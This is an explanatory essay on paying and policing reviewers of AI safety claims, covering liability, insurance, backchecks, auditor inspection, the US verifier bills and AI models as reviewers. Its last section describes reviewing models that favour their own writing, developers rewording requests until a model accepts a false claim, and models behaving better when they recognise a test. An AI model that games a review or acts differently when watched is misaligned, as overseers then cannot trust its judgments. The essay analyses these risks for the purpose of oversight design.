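Two common terms in professional contracts would greatly affect how much the evaluator stands to lose. A *liability cap* limits what she owes the developer, often to some multiple of her fee, but it normally doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. An *indemnity* is the developer's promise to cover what she has to pay other people. With a full indemnity, the evaluator who feared 90 units in damages would return to her old threshold of 33%, as long as the developer could afford to pay.

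In its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI argues that AI companies and their customers should mostly be free to divide liability among themselves by contract. It makes an exception for harm to third parties, since they had no chance to bargain. Someone injured in an attack planned with an AI model would be such a third party.

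It is much less clear whether that person could sue the evaluator. American courts have long worried about making accountants pay an unlimited number of strangers for a careless mistake. They have sometimes been more willing to allow claims for physical injuries. In 1969, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine company whose seal of approval had helped persuade her to buy them. But the victim of an attack wouldn't have chosen the model, and probably wouldn't have heard of its evaluator. There is no settled rule on what an AI evaluator owes such a person.

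Uncertainty about liability could discourage good evaluators as well as careless ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for people who audit in good faith and follow established best practices, while avoiding a "liability gap". Avoiding that gap will be hard because AI evaluation has few established practices. If the required practices were too easy, an evaluator could follow them all, miss an obvious danger and still avoid liability.

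### Certificates that protect the developer

Some lawmakers want to give developers legal protection if a private reviewer certifies them. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in the 2026 session, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has passed a weaker version, a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

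Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that Fathom, the nonprofit that backed SB 813, favours a "rebuttable presumption". A court would assume that a certified developer had met a heightened standard of care unless the victim proved otherwise. The victim could find this difficult because the developer would hold most of the evidence.

Supporters see this as a fair exchange in which developers would accept stricter standards than the law now requires and get more certainty about their liability. If victims rarely win under current law, they might lose little from the shield and gain from the extra care. Some versions would cover only harm from users' misuse of a model, but that is still a wide exception that would include the weapons example.

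Protection from lawsuits also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to a developer. Suppose a certificate is worth 5 units to the developer because it impresses customers. A strict certifier has a 60% chance of approving the model and a lenient one has a 95% chance, so choosing the lenient one is worth an extra 1.75 units on average. Now suppose the developer also expects lawsuits to cost it 50 units, and a certificate would reduce this by 40. The certificate is now worth 45 units, and choosing the lenient certifier is worth an extra 15.75 on average, nine times as much as before.

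Some of that money would probably reach the certifiers. If a certifier stood to lose 20 units of business instead of 5 by refusing, her threshold would rise from 33% to 67%. The developer would also have less to fear from a dangerous release, so the shield could make both the developer and the certifier less cautious.

A possible remedy is to protect the developer only if the certifier takes on some of the risk. Certification would then give the developer no protection in court if the developer had indemnified the certifier. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), which examines the outside experts that companies hire to check their compliance with the law, argues that enforcers shouldn't treat a company leniently for using such experts unless the experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least transparency. It also criticises a doctrine that can stop a company from suing these experts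 for failing to catch the company's own wrongdoing.

### Could an insurer do the reviewing?

The Institute for Law & AI argues in AI Frontiers that developers should have to buy liability insurance instead of choosing and paying their own certifiers. An insurer that accepts a false safety claim has to pay for the resulting harm from its own capital, whereas a certifier may lose nothing.

An insurer can also put a price on the risk, which is more useful than a yes or no. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing 100 units of harm for which the developer would be liable. An insurer would need a premium of at least 2 units to cover this. If better safeguards reduced the chance to 0.5%, the premium could fall to 0.5 units, so the developer would save on premiums by adding them. And if the law required insurance, a developer couldn't shut out every insurer that asked to see its safeguards. Evaluators'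 dependence on developers for access is a problem, and mandatory insurance would reverse some of it.

The proposal needs strong liability to work, because an insurer pays only if the developer is liable. A law like SB 813 would make both the developer and the insurer less careful.

**Losses larger than the insurer's capital.** Suppose the model instead has a 2% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm, and the insurer has only 100 units of capital. The expected harm is 200 units, but the insurer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is 2 units. It could expect a profit from a premium of a little over 2 units, which is about 1% of the expected harm.

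Regulators could make insurers hold more capital or pool their risks, but losses from the largest disasters would still exceed what insurers could pay. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover these losses and charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk. Officials could then raise the fee for a careless developer without going through an insurer. Trout also wants developers to be "strictly and exclusively liable", because they can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. This conflicts with Kraakman's approach, since victims could no longer sue a careless evaluator.

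Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but nobody has much data on AI catastrophes. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. After 20 years, the safer developer has a 98% chance of having had no catastrophe, and the more dangerous one still has an 82% chance. An insurer who relied on past losses would struggle to tell them apart.

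Insurers can partly make up for this by inspecting what they cover. In the nineteenth century, boiler insurers hired engineers to examine boilers, and nuclear insurers inspect plants today. These inspections rely on engineering knowledge of what makes a boiler or a reactor fail, whereas AI insurers would need the same tests that evaluators are still trying to develop.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to discipline them. It finds a similar problem with businesses that use AI, because insurers can't see which models they run or whether their controls exist. An insurer of a few large developers could demand much more information, but it would also depend heavily on each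 customer.

Developers buying liability insurance could still shop around for the insurer that charges the least and asks the fewest questions. An insurer has more reason than an ordinary certifier to be careful, because it loses its own money if it underprices a risk. But premiums arrive every year and a catastrophe may not come for decades, by which time the manager who sold the policy may have collected many bonuses and retired.

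PIP had the liability insurance that French law required, but this didn't lead to the discovery of the industrial gel. The policy covered only harm in France, so many foreign patients couldn't benefit from it.

An employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, raised a similar doubt in an article for the Institute for Law & AI. He asked whether insurers would reduce harm by spreading good practices or merely use legal manoeuvres to protect their customers from liability. Insurers may well find it cheaper to reduce payouts with lawyers than with better safeguards.

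Insurers could also become too cautious. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, even a safe developer would have to stop. A government scheme like Trout's could prevent this by guaranteeing cover at some price.

Trout acknowledges that this solution also has a limit. A government that expects to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to charge developers enough, but it has no such reason when the catastrophe would destroy the government too. It could set the fee for that risk far too low and never have to pay a claim.

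## Arrangements that reward accurate review

A reviewer is *rewarded for accuracy* if she does better when her findings are right and worse when they are wrong, whether or not they favour the developer. A court or an insurer can penalise her for accepting a false claim, but hardly anyone penalises her for rejecting a true one, so she may reject more true claims as well as more false ones.

If a reviewer earned a bonus for every problem she reported, she could earn more by exaggerating small ones. Separating her from the developer isn't enough either. Suppose a proper test takes 2 units of effort and a quick look takes none. If a neutral fund pays her the same fee either way and nobody checks her work, she is better off taking the quick look, and her review would be of little use even though she is completely independent.

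### The backcheck condition

To reward accuracy, somebody has to find out how accurate a report was. In Gujarat, engineers did this by repeating some of the auditors' readings. Suppose a reviewer would gain *g* by filing a false report. The chance of a backcheck is *b*, the chance that a backcheck exposes the false report is *d*, and the penalty if it does is *S*. Her expected penalty is then *b* × *d* × *S*, so honesty pays when

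*b* × *d* × *S* > *g*

If *b* is 0.2, as in Gujarat, and *d* is 0.9, the penalty must be more than 5.6 times the gain. A fine equal to the gain would be far too small, because she would pay it less than one time in five.

The evaluator who wants to keep her client stands to lose 4.5 units if she displeases the company, so the penalty would have to exceed 25 units. If she has five clients worth 5 units each, her whole business is worth 25 units. Even a good system of backchecks might therefore need a penalty as large as the loss of her whole business.

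The table shows how many times larger than the gain the penalty must be when backchecks are less likely to expose a false report.

| Chance that a backcheck exposes a false report | If one report in five gets a backcheck | If every report gets one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 50 | 10 |
| 2% | 250 | 50 |

In AI, *d* depends on what is wrong with the report. If the evaluator invented her scores, rerunning the test on the same model should expose her. If she knowingly used tasks that were too easy, a rerun would only reproduce her result, so the backchecker would have to design better tasks to catch her.

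Because of measurement error, a backcheck can also contradict an honest report. If the chance of that is *f*, an honest reviewer expects some penalties too, and the condition becomes *b* × (*d* − *f*) × *S* > *g*.

Suppose evaluators measure how much a model helps people, with a typical error of two points, and a dishonest evaluator subtracts two points from her result. An oversight board backchecks one report in five by having a second evaluator repeat the measurement. It penalises differences so large that two honest evaluators would produce them only 5% of the time. A backcheck would catch the dishonest evaluator 11% of the time, and the penalty would have to be about 85 times her gain to deter her. If the typical error were half a point, a backcheck would catch her 81% of the time, and a penalty of 6.6 times her gain would be enough.

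The board could do much better by keeping records. If it averaged the differences over 20 backchecks of her work, it would catch her nearly nine times in ten, even with the larger error. Developers release few major models, but each release involves many tests, so a board could plausibly collect 20 backchecks.

### Why paying for catches can fail

In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) model a government that offers auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, and the bounty fails to make audits tougher. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and every company must use an auditor. A careful auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies and a careless one catches none, but being careful costs an extra unit. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding how safe to be, but the government can't tell the two kinds apart.

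If a company will behave safely only when its auditor is careful, a careful auditor has nobody to catch, so she pays for good tools but collects no bounty. Auditors in the model gradually copy whoever earns more, so they stop being careful, and the companies go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from those who miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the auditors' earnings are:

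| Scheme | Careful auditor, whose company behaves safely | Careless auditor, whose company doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| Payment to all, taken back after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the second scheme, many auditors in the model became careful and more companies behaved safely. Another drawback of bounties is that they could tempt auditors to exaggerate. A reputation system can work like a bounty if people mainly trust auditors who have exposed somebody.

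The recommended scheme relies on the government discovering every unsafe company that an auditor misses. Suppose it discovers only a share *m* of them and pays each auditor *P* times the extra cost of careful work. In units of that cost, a careful auditor earns *P* − 1 and a careless one keeps *P* × (1 − *m*) on average, so careful work is more profitable only if *m* × *P* is greater than 1. This is the same as the backcheck condition, with the lost payment as the penalty. If *P* is 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the misses. If it discovered one in ten, it would have to pay auditors more than ten times the extra cost of careful work.

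The benefits also shrink when the model has 10 AI companies instead of 50, and the real market for the most capable AI systems has even fewer. If the payment is too generous, auditors stay careful even where the risks are low, and slow down companies that society would prefer to leave alone. In the model, a government regulator with the same ability to detect problems deterred more unsafe behaviour but caused more of these needless delays, because it never relaxed its scrutiny.

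### Assigned auditors and a common fund

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits, an arrangement closer to the Gujarat scheme. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

Most of the benefit here would come from assigning evaluators to companies, because in the earlier example a public fund changed nothing while the company could still choose its evaluator. The Gujarat results support the full set of changes, including backchecks, but don't show that assignment alone would work.

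Voluntary participation is a weakness because a company that disliked its assigned auditors could stop paying the clearinghouse, even if it could not replace them. If five companies supplied equal shares of the clearinghouse's income, losing one would cost it a fifth of its budget. The clearinghouse could then face some of the pressure that auditors face now, and might learn not to send companies the auditors they dislike. A compulsory fee would avoid this problem.

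The Federation of American Scientists also expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent of politics. That is a reason to leave the testing to private auditors, but politicians could still pressure a federal clearinghouse that accredits and assigns those auditors.

### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee American auditors. The board makes auditors answerable to someone other than their clients.

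The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for her opinion.

Some countries refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) studied the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing their earnings. But countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, and the extra warnings aren't necessarily accurate.

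DeFond and Lennox (2017) came closer to measuring accuracy. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm then failed more of its clients' controls, including those of more clients whose accounts contained errors at the time. This is better evidence of accuracy than stricter auditing alone would be, though auditors also charged higher fees.

The inspections haven't made faulty audits rare. In 2023, inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they examined. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors tend to choose risky ones. A company's accounts can also be correct even if the auditor didn't do enough to check them.

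Inspections also deter much less if auditors know which audits will be inspected. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. One source still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files before the inspectors saw them. In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million. In the backcheck condition, the leak lowered *d* for audits on the list, and KPMG learned from it that *b* was zero for the rest.

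A board that inspected AI evaluators could find out fairly easily whether an evaluator had run the tests she described. Its inspectors would need to know at least as much about dangerous capabilities as she does to judge whether they were the right tests, and AI companies would be trying to hire the same people.

### Changing auditors regularly

Compulsory rotation limits how long a reviewer can work for the same client. It should matter most in her last term, when she has no future work from that client to lose, and would give her little reason to change before then. In the earlier example, losing the prospect of future work would lower her threshold from 33% to 13%.

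Italy long let companies appoint an audit firm for three years and renew the appointment only twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that audit quality was better in the last three-year term, when the firm couldn't be reappointed. However, auditors also know the company best in that term. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that Italian companies reported lower-quality earnings in the first three years after a change of auditor, which suggests that inexperience matters too.

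Evidence from China suggests that inexperience is only part of the explanation. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied a rule requiring the partner in charge of an audit to step aside periodically. Partners required more corrections to a company's accounts in their final year, and their successors required more in their first. The departing partner knew that her successor would soon look at the same accounts, which served as a check on her work.

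An AI developer's next evaluator could check her predecessor's work if she had access to the earlier tests and permission to criticise them. But rotation every year or two would waste much of what an embedded evaluator learns, and only a few organisations may be able to take over. Rotation would also do little to prevent opinion shopping if the developer chose the successor.

### Disclosing conflicts

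Disclosure leaves the reviewer's conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly and from a distance, but received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20. When the estimators knew about this conflict, the advisers suggested about $24.

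The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than people who hadn't heard about the conflict. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the discount, or because they felt the warning made exaggeration fair. Students in a coin-guessing experiment have no professional reputation to protect, so the effect might be smaller among evaluators.

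Disclosure can work better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them when they had the choice. An evaluator who must disclose any job talks with the developer might therefore postpone them until she has finished her report.

Even if an evaluator disclosed her conflicts of interest, readers would find it hard to know how much to discount her report. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who once held shares in an AI company and gave them to his sister, who has now offered him four times his current salary to return. Disclosing all this, under AEF-1 or any other standard, would give readers reason to be suspicious, but they still wouldn't know whether the model's real score was one point or ten points worse than reported.

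### How much can an audit establish?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. They recommend that all developers of frontier models start at AAL-1, the lowest level, where the auditor can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system.

AAL-2 would give a reviewer more non-public information, make her less dependent on the company's statements and cover risks from the company as a whole. It is the proposed near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. The top two levels, which weren't yet feasible in January 2026, would let her rely on even fewer assumptions.

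In the weapons example, an auditor working at AAL-1 might rerun the lab-planning tests and confirm the company's four-point gap without ever learning that rewording a question got a much better answer. An auditor with deeper access could interview the tester or look for results the company left out. Moving up a level should therefore raise *d* in the backcheck condition.

The levels would also stop a developer from presenting a shallow audit as a thorough one, if the developer had to publish the level. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. An audit of a company's safeguards would then expire if the company replaced them.

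A high level of access doesn't stop an auditor from being lenient, though. An auditor who could see everything would know about the six-point gap, but would still have a reason to explain it away if they hoped to be hired again. To address this, the proposal separately recommends waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms, and standard contract terms that make shopping for auditors harder. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

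### A licensed market for verifiers

Two proposals in Congress would create a market of government-licensed independent verification organizations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. The narrower *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July and drew on that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the *FRONTIER Act*, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

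| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who chooses the verifier | The developer | The developer |
| How often the verifier reports | At least every six months | At least every six months |
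| When a bad outcome costs the verifier its licence | If a model it verified proves inadequately protected against catastrophe | The same, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to make adequate fixes it recommended |

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, so some of these details may have changed. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three main AI bills before Congress, though it would still let the government block dangerous models.

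The government's power to revoke a verifier's licence is the most promising part of this arrangement, because it puts the verifier's whole business at risk, whereas a dissatisfied client can withdraw only its own custom. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". But verifiers would be competing for developers' business, and they can be held accountable only for outcomes that somebody can see. A verifier that wrongly accepted a claim about a rare catastrophe would probably keep its licence for years. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations could do the work.

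Both texts define protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This sensibly accounts for the benefits lost when a useful model is held back. The penalty is less balanced, because a verifier could lose her licence over a false acceptance but not over a false rejection. Under the July version, she could protect herself by recommending every fix she could think of. Her client would push her to recommend fewer, but nothing ensures that the two pressures would cancel out.

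The June draft includes something like a backcheck, an extra audit that the government could require to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. However, the developer would have to obtain the audit, and the draft doesn't require a different verifier to carry it out. A repeat by the same verifier, or by one the developer picked, would be much less likely to expose a false report.

The draft's verification rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Suppose a licence earns a verifier 25 units a year, and she would gain 4.5 by filing a false report. If there is a 20% chance of a backcheck and a 90% chance that it exposes her, the threat of losing her licence deters her only if she would lose more than 25 units. In the final year she would have at most 25 left to lose, so the threat would no longer be strong enough if she expected the rules to lapse.

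The July version reduces some other pressures. Developers would have to give verifiers unredacted information, and verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, which leaves less opportunity to soften them. A separate yearly audit would check whether large developers had followed their safety frameworks. Developers couldn't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, but they could still hire a different auditor the next year.

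The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Both bills are narrow by this standard because they define a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier could assess such risks with perfect accuracy and still not cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself.

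The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for these audits at 391 employers and found only 18. Employers had wide discretion over whether their tools fell under the law, so a missing audit wasn't necessarily a violation. Better incentives for auditors can't help if a company can decide that it doesn't need an audit.

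### AI models as reviewers

An AI model that reviews safety claims has no fees, job or friends at the developer to lose. It could also review every claim, and every human reviewer's report, for very little money. But the developer might supply the model, the evidence and the instructions, and could use any of them to influence the verdict.

A developer could, for instance, ask the model whether the tests followed the safety framework but not whether the framework was good. It could leave the awkward result about rewording out of the files. The reviewing model could also be a version of the one under review. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that some earlier language models recognised their own writing and tended to rate it more highly than other writing of similar quality.

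Opinion shopping would also become almost free. Suppose a model accepts a particular false claim for 10% of the ways a developer might word the request. If the developer tries 20 wordings and the errors are independent, it has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. It could then publish that review and delete the others. If it had a copy of the reviewing model, it could also keep rewriting its safety case until the model accepted it.

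Anyone relying on a model's review would need to know how well the model judges safety work, and a small test wouldn't settle that. If a model had to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 100 pairs, guessing would get about 50 right, and a score of 60 would be barely distinguishable from guessing. A model might also be better at checking safety claims than at choosing between proposals, because a claim may contain a definite error to find.

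Even a weak AI reviewer might help decide which reports people should check. Suppose a model flags 60% of false reports and 40% of true ones, and false reports are rare. If human backcheckers have time for a fifth of all reports, they could check half of the flagged ones. A false report's chance of a backcheck would rise from 20% to 30%, and the penalty needed to deter it would fall from 5.6 to 3.7 times the gain. If the model did no better than chance, using it would be no better than choosing reports at random.

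Penalising reviewers solely because the model flags them would be a mistake. At those error rates, even if every report were checked, the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain from lying to make honesty the better choice. But the model would wrongly flag 40% of honest reviewers, so honest reviewers would lose more than twice that gain on average, and many would reasonably find other work.

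An oversight body could reduce the developer's influence by choosing the model, writing its instructions and keeping both secret. It could also measure the model's accuracy by giving it 1,000 safety cases, half of them with planted errors, and counting how many it judged correctly, which would be hard to do with human reviewers. This would give reasonable estimates of *d* and *f* for the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant, but it would be less informative about unfamiliar kinds. A model that recognised the cases as a test might also review them more carefully than real ones.
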